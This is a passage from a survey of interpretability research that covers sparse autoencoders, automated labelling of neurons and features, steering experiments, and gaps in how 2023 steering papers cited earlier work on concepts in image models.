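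In 2023, two groups made sparse autoencoders the usual tool for discovering concepts without labels, one led by Cunningham and one at Anthropic led by Bricken. The Anthropic group decomposed a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model into more than 4,000 features. A year later, Anthropic extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet. Unlike the older methods, a sparse autoencoder learns from small batches of data with the same software and hardware as any other neural network, so researchers can train it on hundreds of millions of activation vectors.

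Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard equations. For an activation vector *a*, the encoder computes the codes *z*, and the decoder uses them to compute a reconstruction *â*:

*z* = σ(*E*(*a* − *b*))

*â* = *Dz* + *b*

*E* and *D* are matrices of learned weights, *b* is a learned offset, and σ is a function such as the ReLU. The columns of *D* are the directions in the dictionary, so *D* plays the part of *V*, and *z* is one row of *U*. Training minimises

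‖*a* − *â*‖² + λ(|*z*₁| + |*z*₂| + ...)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second, an L1 penalty, penalises large codes, which pushes most codes to zero. The directions need a fixed length, usually 1, because training could otherwise shrink the penalty by making the codes tiny and the directions huge.

The penalty makes the codes too small. If one feature is present with strength 1, its best code minimises (1 − *z*)² + λ*z*, which gives *z* = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the code is 0.9 instead of 1. Newer designs avoid this error. A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the *K* largest codes, while a JumpReLU SAE sets any code below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged.

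The penalty can also merge concepts. Describing the patch (2, 2) as "eyes" plus "mouth" takes codes of 2 and 2, which add up to 4. If the dictionary has room for a third direction, (0.71, 0.71), a single code of 2.83 describes the same patch with a smaller penalty. An SAE may therefore learn "eyes with mouth" as a single feature because the two often occur together, even if the network treats them separately.

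### Three directions in a plane

An SAE is supposed to separate concepts that overlap because the layer has more concepts than units. Its ability to separate them depends on how many are present together. For example, a layer with two units might represent three concepts with unit-length directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The encoder takes the dot product of the activation vector with each direction and applies a ReLU.

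| Concepts present, each at strength 1 | Activation vector | Dot products | Codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The encoder recovers a concept exactly when it is the only one present. When two are present, it identifies the right pair but at half strength, because each reduces the other's dot product by 0.5. Doubling the encoder's weights would correct the strengths for the pair but would double the strength it outputs for a single concept.

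When all three concepts are present, their directions cancel and the activations are the same as for an input with no concepts, so no encoder can tell the two cases apart. For the pair, the activations still contain the information needed to recover the concepts. A slower method that searched for the best non-negative codes for each input would find (1, 1, 0), so the error comes from computing the codes in a single step.

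Unequal strengths cause another error. If the first concept has strength 1 and the second 0.4, the dot products are 0.8, −0.1 and −0.7. The second concept disappears from the codes, as would any neighbour less than half as strong as the first.

### Dictionaries that change with the seed

Two SAEs trained on the same activations can find different directions, so the example's assumption that the SAE has found the right ones may not hold. SAE training starts from random weights generated from a number called the seed. In 2025, Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed, and found that the SAEs shared just 30% of their features.

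In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in image models. They measured stability by training each kind of dictionary four times, matching the directions from different runs one to one, and averaging the cosine similarities of the matched pairs. A stability of 1 would mean identical dictionaries. The table shows results for DINOv2 with 2,000 features. Convex NMF is a version of NMF that can handle negative activations.

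| Method | Variance explained | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with L1 penalty | 83.9% | 0.71 |
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.54 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 89.9% | 0.54 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.93 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.93 |

The SAEs reconstructed the activations far better than NMF but were much less stable. The team roughly interprets the average of 0.54 to mean that about half the concepts reappear with a different seed and the rest are new. But the average can't establish this, because it would also be 0.54 if every direction had moved by the same moderate angle. The second most important feature for "rabbit" in one run had no close counterpart in another, with a cosine similarity of only 0.58.

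An archetypal SAE requires each direction to be a weighted average of real activation vectors, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. In an ordinary SAE, a direction can point anywhere, including where no real activation lies. Using all the vectors would be too slow, so the researchers first reduce them to 32,000 k-means centres. The relaxed version also allows each direction to move a short distance from its average.

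The relaxed version was as stable as NMF and explained almost as much variance as the TopK SAE. But some of this stability may come from how training starts. In the published code, each direction begins at one of the k-means centres, so runs with the same centres start with the same dictionary.

Stable features could also be consistently wrong. To check for this, the team made collages of four objects each, such as different gems, and trained dictionaries with as many features as there were kinds of object. They measured how accurately the best feature for each kind of object indicated whether it was present. With DINOv2, accuracy was 81% for the TopK SAE and 94% for the relaxed archetypal SAE. There were 9 to 20 kinds of object, so always answering "absent" would have been right 56–80% of the time, which makes the TopK result look poor.

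In *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, Squires and Ravikumar (2026) treat concepts as hidden causes of the activations and ask when the data are enough to determine them. Suppose the strengths of the concepts are independent and follow normal distributions with mean 0 and variance 1, and a matrix *G* mixes them into activations. The activations are then also normal, with mean 0 and covariance *GG*ᵀ. Replacing *G* with *GR*, where *R* is any rotation, gives the covariance *GRR*ᵀ*G*ᵀ, which equals *GG*ᵀ, so no amount of data could distinguish the two sets of concepts.

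Real concepts are probably not normally distributed, and sparse methods rely on concepts being absent most of the time. The framework makes such assumptions explicit, so researchers can prove whether a method has a unique answer before they train it. However, such a proof only applies to data that meet the assumptions, and nobody knows the true distribution of concepts in a language model.

### Random networks and plain probes

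Even a stable dictionary may reflect the data more than the network. Heap and colleagues tested this in 2025 by training SAEs on transformers with random weights. The features received automated interpretability scores similar to those for trained transformers. This can happen because a random transformer still passes on a lot of information about its input. For example, each word has its own embedding, so an SAE can find a feature for a particular word even if the network has learned nothing. A high interpretability score is therefore weak evidence that training produced a feature, though the result doesn't show that features from trained networks are meaningless.

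SAEs have also done worse than simpler methods when researchers already know which concept they want. In Wu and colleagues' *AxBench*, linear probes detected concepts better than SAE features did, even when the researchers used labelled examples to choose the features. In 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues tested probes trained on SAE features on 113 classification tasks, including under conditions where SAEs might be expected to help, such as scarce or mislabelled examples. Adding these probes to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve performance.

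In March 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind announced that they were giving SAEs lower priority, partly because SAEs did worse than a simple probe at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) treats the decision as evidence that the whole field has produced almost nothing and should receive fewer resources. Its author works on representation engineering, a competing approach. The conclusion goes well beyond the experiment. The probe should be expected to do better at this task because it learns from labels for the concept it has to detect, while an SAE learns only to reconstruct activations.

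The mismatch between reconstruction and usefulness also shows up in image classification. Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, used SAEs to steer CLIP without labels. For each image, they strengthened all of its active features by the same factor and added the resulting change to the original activation vector *x*. They prove that the result is

*x* + α(*x* − *b*) + αε

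where *b* is the SAE's offset, which is close to the average activation, α is the strength of the steering, and ε is the SAE's reconstruction error. This raised accuracy by up to 4.1 percentage points, from 64.0% to 68.1% on a set of small photographs in 100 classes. On photographs of birds, the gain was about one point.

The formula makes it doubtful that the features themselves cause the improvement. If the SAE were perfect, ε would be zero, and the method would move each image away from the average, which requires no SAE. Chatzoudis and colleagues also tested choosing features using similar images and their true labels. This raised accuracy on the small photographs to 85.4%, only slightly more than the 84.1% from steering CLIP's activations directly with the same labels. They conclude that the features that matter most for reconstruction are often not the ones that matter for the task.

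### Unexpected concepts and missing ones

These comparisons test SAEs on concepts that somebody has already named. Peng and colleagues argued in 2025 that this is the wrong use for SAEs, and that they are better suited to finding concepts nobody had thought of. A probe can't do this because it needs labels to train on.

Among 16,000 features in DINOv2, researchers using the relaxed archetypal SAE found one for the shadows of dogs, one for barbers but not their customers, and one for the edges of petals. Few people would have put these on a list of concepts to test. The examples are hand-picked, and the suggestion that DINOv2 uses the shadows to estimate depth is a guess. But a discovered feature can serve as a hypothesis. Once someone has noticed the shadow feature, they can collect labelled examples and check the concept in the same way as any other. A dictionary that changes with the random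 seed therefore does less harm when it is used to find hypotheses, and a second run may turn up more of them.

Instability makes it hard to claim that a dictionary is complete, and researchers can conclude little from a feature's absence. Kulkarni and colleagues trained an SAE with 65,536 features on CLIP's image encoder, using ImageNet photographs, and automatically labeled each feature with the closest match from a list of concepts. When they used the concepts from Broden, 96% were assigned to at least one feature. When they used two longer lists related to ImageNet, 27% and 45% of the concepts were not assigned to any feature. Because each feature gets only one label, some of these concepts may be missing only because a near-synonym matched slightly better.

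They also scored every feature on interpretability, meaning how well its label fitted, and on how well it could steer LLaVA, a language model that accepts images. Only 19% of features were above average on both, but because the cut-offs are averages, many features would fall below them however good the SAE was. About 39% were above average for interpretability and 44% for steering, so if the two scores were unrelated, 17% would be above average on both. A clear label is therefore a poor guide to whether a feature can steer the model.

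Their remedy reintroduces labelled concepts. They delete the features with the lowest combined scores, then add a concept bottleneck, a small set of new codes, one for each concept the user wants but the remaining features lack. They train the new codes to match their labels, make up for the information lost with the deleted features, and steer the output. The combined model scored 32.1% higher on interpretability and 14.5% higher on steering than the ordinary SAE. Part of this gain is automatic, because deleting the lowest-scoring features raises the average of those same scores.

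SAEs were still widely used in 2026, despite DeepMind's decision. Squires and Ravikumar count them among the standard techniques for extracting concepts, but warn that many such methods don't reliably recover a single set of features. Jørgensen and Hansen steered a model with SAE features that year, but they needed human-written tags to find the right features.

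## Describing units and features in words

A sparse autoencoder with 34 million features produces 34 million unnamed directions. Researchers studying image networks had already faced a smaller version of this problem, and in 2017 Network Dissection labeled each unit with the best-matching concept from a fixed list. Later methods replaced the list entry with a logical formula, then with a short phrase, and finally with a description written by a language model. The labels became more expressive and much cheaper to produce, but the most popular way of scoring the newest ones was in one respect less strict than Network Dissection's score.

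### Joining concepts with AND, OR and NOT

The best concept on a list can still describe a unit poorly. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, give the example of a unit in a scene classifier that responds to most kinds of sports field. Network Dissection labels it "bullring" because that is the single concept that overlaps with it best. Their method describes such a unit by joining concepts with AND, OR and NOT.

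The inputs and the score (intersection over union) are the same as in Network Dissection. Suppose a unit marks 100 pixels, of which 40 show tennis courts and 40 show baseball fields, and the collection contains 60 pixels of each. "Tennis court" scores 40 / 120 = 0.33, while "tennis court OR baseball field" scores 80 / 140 = 0.57.

With 1,105 concepts, there are too many formulas to try them all. Mu and Andreas therefore use beam search, which repeatedly extends the ten best formulas found so far with one more concept in every possible way and keeps the ten best results. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points out that this can miss the best formula, and estimates that an exhaustive search in the same setting would take 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations.

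Allowing formulas of up to ten concepts raised the average score in the classifier's last convolutional layer from 0.059 to 0.099. For the "bullring" unit, the score rose from 0.05 to 0.17. Some increase is automatic, because allowing longer formulas adds candidates without removing the single-concept ones. The reader also has to interpret a long formula, for example by noticing that "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" probably means vertical rails, a concept the list lacks. Mu and Andreas read the formulas for 128 units and judged that 69% described a meaningful combination, while 31% included unrelated concepts.

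They applied the same method to a language network three years before researchers asked GPT-4 to label neurons. The network took two sentences and classified the second as following from the first, contradicting it or doing neither. The concepts included common words, parts of speech and the proportion of words the two sentences shared. One unit made the network more likely to answer "contradiction" when the first sentence contained "man" and the second didn't.

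In the image network, predictions were more accurate on inputs that activated well-described units (a correlation of 0.31 between score and accuracy). In the language network, the correlation was negative (−0.60). Mu and Andreas explain that a few words can't capture the reasoning this task requires, so a unit that a simple formula describes well is probably following a shortcut, even though its label is accurate.

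### Captions and word matching

Formulas can only combine concepts that somebody has marked in pictures. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, removed this restriction with a method called MILAN, which writes a phrase. For each unit, it takes the 15 pictures that activate the unit most and masks everything except the regions where the unit was active. The team showed such sets for about 20,000 units from seven networks to three people each and asked what the regions had in common. They used the 60,000 answers to train two models. One estimates *p*(*d* | *E*), the probability that a person would describe the set of regions *E* with the phrase *d*. The other estimates *p*(*d*), the probability of that phrase for any unit at all. MILAN picks the phrase with the highest value of

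log *p*(*d* | *E*) − 0.2 log *p*(*d*)

The second term favours specific phrases. Suppose the first model gives "objects" a probability of 0.10 and "splashes of water" 0.08, while the second gives them 0.05 and 0.0001. With natural logarithms, "objects" scores −1.70 and "splashes of water" scores higher, at −0.68.

The team compared the labels with people's descriptions using BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. A higher score means a closer match. MILAN's training data included none of the networks in the table.

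| Network and training images | Logical formula | Network Dissection | Likeliest caption | MILAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, objects | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| AlexNet, scenes | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| ResNet152, objects | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| ResNet152, scenes | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

MILAN had an advantage over the two older methods because it was trained on the same kind of human-written phrases that the test used as correct answers. The people who wrote those phrases saw only the 15 images that activated each unit most, so the score measures how well MILAN imitates a person looking at those images, not how well its phrase fits the unit's behaviour on other images. Hernandez and colleagues call this test a sanity check and give more weight to what the labels can be used for.

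One test of MILAN's labels used a classifier trained on pictures of ten classes. Half of the training pictures had the correct class name written in the corner, while the test pictures had random names. The labels identified 300 units that responded to text. Removing 13 of these raised test accuracy from 58.8% to 63.7%, while removing units without regard to their labels raised it by less than one percentage point. The researchers used the test pictures to decide when to stop removing units, but accuracy still rose by 3.1 points when they didn't.

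Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, did without human descriptions. They relied on CLIP, a pair of networks trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. Their method needs a collection of unlabelled pictures and a list of words, such as the 20,000 most common in English, and works in three steps:

1. Use CLIP to measure how well each word matches each picture.
2. Run the same pictures through the network under study and record the unit's average activation on each.
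3. Choose the word whose matches best fit the unit's activations.

The measure of fit makes a large difference. Oikarinen and Weng tested several on the output units of ResNet-50, where each unit's correct label is the name of its class. Choosing from the 1,000 class names, cosine similarity gave the correct label for 15.9% of units, compared with 95.0% for their preferred measure. That measure uses only the 100 pictures that activate the unit most and, like MILAN, penalises words that would suit any unit. In one experiment, it named 46 of 118 dog breeds correctly even though the picture collection contained no dogs.

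Output units are an easy test because training forces them to match the class names. For hidden units, two evaluators looked at each unit's top ten pictures and rated the label as a match (1), a partial match (0.5) or no match (0), giving an average of 0.655. Crowd workers gave the labels 3.57 out of 5 and random words 2.61, which suggests that people are rather generous when they judge labels this way.

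CLIP-Dissect took under four minutes to label five layers of ResNet-50, while MILAN took 55 minutes, Network Dissection took over four hours, and labeling with logical formulas took well over 14 hours. Vision researchers could therefore label units quickly and with a large vocabulary before GPT-4 existed, although someone still had to supply the list of words or the human-written captions.

### Explain, simulate and score

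Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had one language model describe the neurons of another. The procedure for each neuron has three steps:

1. Explain: GPT-4 reads excerpts that strongly activate the neuron, with the activation at each token, and writes a short description.
2. Simulate: GPT-4 receives only the description and some text, and predicts the neuron's activation at each token.
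3. Score: the researchers compute the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

OpenAI published GPT-4's descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. People wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did. Scores improved when GPT-4 thought of possible counterexamples and revised its description after seeing how the neuron responded to them.

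The low scores could reflect bad descriptions or neurons that no short description fits. High scores are also hard to interpret. In their survey of these methods, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) object that the score depends on a second opaque model, so it may reflect the simulator's skill at spotting patterns as well as the quality of the description.

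Researchers soon applied the procedure to sparse autoencoder features. Simulation takes a lot of compute because the model has to predict a number for every token. In 2024, Paulo and colleagues replaced it with simpler tasks. In "detection", a language model reads the label and several texts and decides which texts activate the feature. In "fuzzing", it reads texts with some tokens highlighted and decides whether the highlighted tokens activate the feature. They also added a score based on interventions.

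EleutherAI estimated that its method could label 1.5 million GPT-2 features for $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. No team of people could read the examples for that many features, so automatic labels are usually the only ones available.

### What the strongest examples hide

A label can look perfect on a feature's strongest activations and still be wrong for most of the tokens that activate it. Suppose a text has 10,000 tokens, of which 80 are about coffee. A feature is active on 200 tokens, and 60 of those are about coffee, concentrated among the strongest activations. As a detector of coffee, the feature has a precision of 60 / 200 = 30% and a recall of 60 / 80 = 75%.

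| Tokens counted as active | About coffee | Precision | Recall | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 strongest | 20 | 100% | 25% | 0.25 |
| 50 strongest | 45 | 90% | 56% | 0.53 |
| All 200 | 60 | 30% | 75% | 0.27 |

Someone who reads only the 20 strongest examples will label the feature "coffee" and have no reason to doubt it. A detection test can miss the same error. If half the test tokens come from the 20 strongest and half from the inactive ones, predictions based on the label are 99.9% correct. If the active half comes from all 200 active tokens, the figure is 65%. The top examples can't show whether the weak activations are unimportant noise or most of what the feature does.

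Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues described this danger in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), two years before researchers used GPT-4 to label neurons. Within one collection of text, the sentences that most activated a given BERT neuron often shared an obvious pattern, but in another collection the same neuron's top sentences could share a quite different one. The same happened with combinations of neurons, so switching from units to directions doesn't avoid the problem. The team recommended testing every interpretation on several collections. Two of its members, Viégas and Wattenberg, had also worked on the original paper on concept activation vectors.

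Vision researchers gave similar warnings before and after the BERT paper. The rotation experiments of 2017 had shown that a direction with very consistent top images could score worse than a single unit over the whole collection. Hernandez and colleagues cited the BERT paper when they cautioned readers about MILAN's labels. Oikarinen and Weng reported in an appendix that their labels fit the top 0.1% of images well, but images sampled from the top 1% and 5% often showed quite different things. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) makes the same criticism of logical formulas and addresses it by dividing a unit's activations into several ranges and finding a formula for each.

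Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, then measured how often GPT-4's labels were wrong. They sampled 300 neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted each label, and the team put these into sentences to see whether the neuron responded. They also searched a large body of text for whatever activated the neuron and checked whether it fitted the label.

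Precision and recall here are the reverse of those in the coffee example, because the label is treated as a prediction of the neuron's activity. For labels from the top 0.6% of neurons by GPT-4's score, precision was 0.64, meaning that the neurons responded to 64% of the words that fitted their labels. Recall was 0.50, so half of what activated the neurons didn't fit their labels. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" and "Philadelphia" but not to "Thursday".

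The labels were still much better than chance. GPT-4's had a combined score of 0.56, compared with 0 for labels paired with neurons at random. For groups of neurons, the advantage almost disappeared. A trained probe on 16 neurons scored 0.73 when the neurons shared a label and 0.69 when they were random. The original score was also nearly useless for telling better labels from worse ones, with a correlation of 0.1, though a weak correlation is expected when every label in the sample has an original score above 0.8.

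Huang and colleagues explain how a poor label can get a high score. Simulation scoring used ten excerpts for each neuron, five with its top activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The top excerpts all contain "2000". If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", there is a 0.5% chance that the five random excerpts will include it, so the error will almost never lower the score.

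Network Dissection would have caught this mistake. It compares a unit with every labelled example of a concept, so if the two years are equally common, the label scores 0.5 instead of 1. Working without a labelled collection gave language-model researchers an open vocabulary, but they lost this check. Huang and colleagues restored it by having a language model produce the missing examples. *CoSy* (2024) does something similar for image networks. It generates pictures from a label and compares the unit's response to them with its response to control pictures.

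### A coffee feature that responds to coffins

Sparse autoencoders are supposed to produce features that are easier to describe than neurons. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tested some of these features in Llama 3.1 8B. They used published autoencoders with about 32,000 features per layer and labels written by the language model o4-mini.

Many features behaved as their labels described. One labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese. Strengthening it changed the model's stated favourite drink from a margarita to coffee.

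Another feature, labelled "references to coffee", responded to the token "coff", including in "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it and gave the model a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". This steering result was consistent with the feature's actual activations and showed that the label was wrong. Similarly, a feature labelled "Morocco" responded to "mor" in "morsel" and "morals", and one supposedly about exposure to hazards or influential experiences also responded to exposure in photography.

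CLIP-Dissect made the same kind of mistake in 2022, labelling one unit "zebra" and another "underwater" when they probably detected stripes and the colour blue. Both labels name something meaningful that often occurs with a simpler property. A "coffee" label and a "coff" label predict the same activations in nearly all text. Telling them apart requires deliberately testing words such as "coffin", because random test sentences seldom contain them.

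Labels also failed to distinguish between features. Ronge and colleagues found five features about coffee in a single layer, with labels such as "references to cafés and coffee culture". For each label, they chose ten terms that should have fit it best. Only two of the five features responded more strongly to their own list than the other four did. One feature, labelled as being about "drinks, particularly wine and coffee", didn't respond to "coffee" alone but did respond to "cup of poison". Three features in different layers shared the label "references to coffee" but responded differently to the same text.

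The researchers' results show that a search through the labels for "coffee" would return several features that do different things, and that someone who wanted to steer the model couldn't pick the right one by its label. The results don't show what share of labels is wrong, because the researchers looked for problems and chose their examples by hand.

### Labels that don't predict effects

An accurate description of what activates a feature may still reveal little about what the feature does. OpenAI acknowledged this in 2023 with the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The neuron might prepare the model to write a capital letter or help it count sentences, but a label based on the input would be the same in either case.

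Huang and colleagues tested the effects of labelled neurons directly. For a neuron labelled "years", for example, they would run the model on "The year after 2000 is", record the neuron's activation, and insert it into a run on "The year after 2023 is". If the neuron carries the year that the model uses, the answer should change to 2001. They tested neurons labelled with numbers, verbs, times and places in this way, singly and in groups, and found little or no effect. This is weaker evidence against the labels than the errors in precision and recall, because a neuron can respond to years exactly as described while many others carry the same information.

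Vision researchers faced the same question in 2018, when they removed selective units and disagreed about whether the damage matched what the units appeared to detect. Their results, and those from later removing units that MILAN labelled as text detectors, supported the labels more strongly, at least for particular classes.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, found a feature in Qwen3-1.7B whose effect depended on the strength of steering. It was most active when the model gave disclaimers about being an AI, and they labelled it accordingly. Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained such a disclaimer. At a strength of +500, about a third of the typical length of the activation vector, the model often switched to the voice of a contemplative philosopher. At +1,000, the disclaimers disappeared.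 Steering a similar feature in Gemma-2-2B at −200 replaced the disclaimer with a collective "we".

The Gemma answers were fully coherent, but only a minority of the Qwen answers at +500 were. A further search through 50 Qwen features found no other coherent switch, partly because most of the text was already incoherent at the strengths where its style changed. The result therefore clearly shows that testing a label at one strength can mislead, but it provides little evidence about how often this matters.

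The researchers also suppressed three features whose labels concerned philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder at the cosmos. Suppressing any one of them left a recipe for tomato soup intact, but suppressing all three filled it with placeholder text. By a strict count, 7 of 72 answers had this fault, compared with 6 of 2,400 when the researchers instead added random directions that distorted the activations by the same amount. A reader would not guess from the three labels that the features matter for recipes.

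Larger studies suggest that the mismatch between inputs and effects is common. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen cite work by Arad and colleagues, who found that features seldom score well on both how clearly their inputs fit a concept and how clearly they push the output towards it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues responded in 2025 by describing features based on the words they make the model more likely to write. These labels are more useful for steering the model, while labels based on inputs are more useful for monitoring what it is reading.

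Most researchers still test only whether a description predicts which inputs activate a unit or feature. Feldhus and Kopf's table of evaluation methods lists 11 studies that correlate simulated with actual activations and three that intervene on the model.

### Agents and trained describers

More recent methods try to gather better evidence for each label. MAIA (Shaham and colleagues, 2024) gives a model that handles text and images tools for experimenting on an image network. The model can generate or edit pictures, see how a unit responds, and revise its description. In principle, such an agent could check whether a coffee feature responds to spelling by trying "coffin" before settling on a label. But it may not test the relevant alternatives, so its final label still needs a test on examples it didn't choose.

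Another approach skips the examples and trains a model to describe activations in words. *DeViL* (2023) did this for image networks. Its average BERTScore against the human descriptions collected for MILAN was 0.382, compared with 0.362 for MILAN and 0.381 for an ordinary captioning method. In late 2025, Karvonen and colleagues trained language models, called "activation oracles", to take activation vectors as input and answer questions about them in plain language.

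Descriptions in words are convenient, but a model trained to produce fluent ones will do so whether or not they match the activation. MILAN, for example, described a unit that responded to food, animals and brass instruments as detecting "noodle dishes". An activation oracle can also base its answer on what texts usually contain. To test whether the answer comes from the activation, researchers need cases where the usual answer is wrong.

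Researchers also continue to work on the older kinds of label. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) returns to logical formulas but uses a model to mark the concepts in each picture, so users can add a concept without asking people to label thousands of pixels. The model may make errors, but its marks let users check a label against every picture in a collection, including those that barely activate the unit.

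## Tracing who cited whom

Several warnings from research on images and word embeddings came up again a few years later in research on language models. One explanation, which some critics have given publicly, is that the later researchers hadn't read the earlier papers. Reference lists are the obvious place to check, although researchers may cite papers they haven't read or leave out papers they have.

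### How to check a reference list

Anyone checking a paper for missing citations should decide beforehand which works it ought to cite, because it is easy to fault a paper for whatever turns out to be missing. These works need to be older than the paper and relevant to what it does. A paper on steering, for instance, has little reason to cite a method for naming units. The version of the paper also matters, because researchers often add references after peer review. In *Activation Addition*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) steered GPT-2 with the difference between its activations for two prompts. Later versions of their paper even have a different title.

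Searching for surnames can mislead. The name "Hernandez" appears in the reference list of Zou and colleagues, but the entry is a 2023 paper on editing a language model's knowledge. MILAN, the 2022 method for describing units, has the same first author and isn't on the list. (The name "Zou" needs care too. James Zou worked on both the 2016 paper about debiasing word embeddings and ACE, while Andy Zou was the first author of *Representation Engineering*.)

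The last step is to find where the text mentions each work and why. An earlier work counts as discussed if researchers explain what it did or how their own method differs from it. Often they only cite it in brackets after a general statement, which tells the reader little more than that the work exists.

### Two steering papers from 2023

The table shows the results of this check on the first versions of two papers that helped make steering popular. For the paper by Zou and colleagues, it covers the reference list. For the paper by Turner and colleagues, it covers the related-work section.

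| Earlier work | Zou and colleagues | Turner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | Cited in passing | Omitted |
| TCAV | Cited in passing | Omitted |
| ACE or CRAFT | Omitted | Omitted |
| MILAN | Omitted | Omitted |
| Debiasing of word embeddings | Cited in passing | Omitted |
| Standard papers on probing | Omitted | Omitted |

The rows for ACE, CRAFT and MILAN are weak evidence of a gap, because those methods discover or describe concepts, while both teams started with concepts they had chosen. The table also doesn't support conclusions about the early sparse autoencoder papers or OpenAI's work on describing neurons, whose reference lists could be quite different.

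Zou and colleagues cite Network Dissection, Net2Vec and TCAV in a single sentence, for finding concepts in neurons or directions. They then say that this work mostly concerned vision models and move on to recent research on language models. Their references on language include work on word embeddings from 2013 and 2016 and the sentiment neuron from 2017, but most of the rest date from 2022 and 2023. They cite almost none of the probing research from the years in between, and leave out control tasks and amnesic probing.

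They also cite some original methods without the criticism that followed. They cite the 2016 debiasing paper by Bolukbasi and colleagues for its finding that word embeddings reflect gender bias, but not Gonen and Goldberg, who showed in 2019 how much of that bias survived the debiasing. They cite TCAV but not Pfau and colleagues, who criticised its significance test in 2021, or Ramaswamy and colleagues, who showed in 2022 how much the results depend on the example images. For saliency maps, however, they cite four critical papers. Citing the criticism matters more than mentioning TCAV by name, because a researcher who wants to avoid an old mistake needs to know about the paper that exposed it.

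The citations also had little effect on how Zou and colleagues presented their approach. In the introduction, they contrast two views of the brain, one based on individual neurons and their connections and the other on patterns across populations of neurons. They write that the second view "currently has no analogue in machine learning", yet two pages later they cite Net2Vec and TCAV, which both look for concepts in combinations of units. They may have meant that nobody had built a whole research programme on the idea, but they don't explain the distinction.

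Saphra and Wiegreffe report that Yonatan Belinkov, who had published a review of probing in 2022, complained on social media that the paper failed to engage with a large body of work from the previous five years or so, including direct precedents and better baselines. The reference list supports him on probing. It includes two papers he co-wrote, but both are about locating and editing facts in language models. The list also includes the best-known papers on concept-based explainability, so his complaint does not show that the team overlooked that field. The larger omission was in research on language models, which the team was studying.

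Turner and colleagues cite different predecessors: image generators in which adding a vector produces a smile, arithmetic on word vectors, and a 2020 method that uses a classifier to push a language model's activations towards an attribute. They also cite their own earlier experiments with agents that navigate mazes. They say their method, activation addition, differs from the work on images and word vectors because it computes its vectors without training, works on activations instead of embeddings or weights, and lets the user specify the goal in plain language.

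The first two differences would have been harder to defend against concept activation vectors (CAVs). A CAV is also a direction in activation space, and computing one as a difference of means, as Martin suggested in 2019, requires no training either. However, TCAV never adds the direction to a running network to change its output. Turner and colleagues organised their review around ways of controlling a language model's output, so it was reasonable for them to leave TCAV out.

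Later papers on steering could start from earlier ones. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) compares its method with activation addition and with the use of linear probes to find "truthful" attention heads. It uses hundreds of pairs of examples, instead of a single pair, to reduce noise. A newcomer who followed only these comparisons would learn a good deal about the methods of 2023 but very little about the older way of computing a direction from many examples.

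Evidence from the other direction is more recent and limited to a few papers. Pahde and colleagues cited neither Zou and colleagues nor Marks and Tegmark, but Wenkmann and Garreau cited Zou and colleagues in 2026. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argued that explainability research should spend less effort on new methods and more on definitions and evaluation. They introduce concept-based methods with the example of a sparse autoencoder, citing Anthropic's 2023 paper. They also cite *AxBench* and Google DeepMind's report on deprioritizing sparse autoencoders. By 2026, researchers who write about explainability in general could hardly miss this work, but these few papers can't show how common such citations are.

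### Published counts

Several researchers have counted papers, topics or citations in interpretability. Their figures help explain how concept-based explainability reappeared in research on language-model internals, but none measures how often that research cites work on concepts in image models.

The oldest figure comes from an analysis that Saphra published in 2021, which Saphra and Wiegreffe use in their history. At ICML 2020, a leading machine-learning conference, more than three times as many papers cited work from CVPR, a computer vision conference, as cited work from any one of the main language-processing conferences. The count covers all of machine learning, so it is only indirect evidence about interpretability. It suggests that someone who came to language models from general machine learning would have known the vision literature better than the literature on probing. The references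 of Zou and colleagues fit this pattern.

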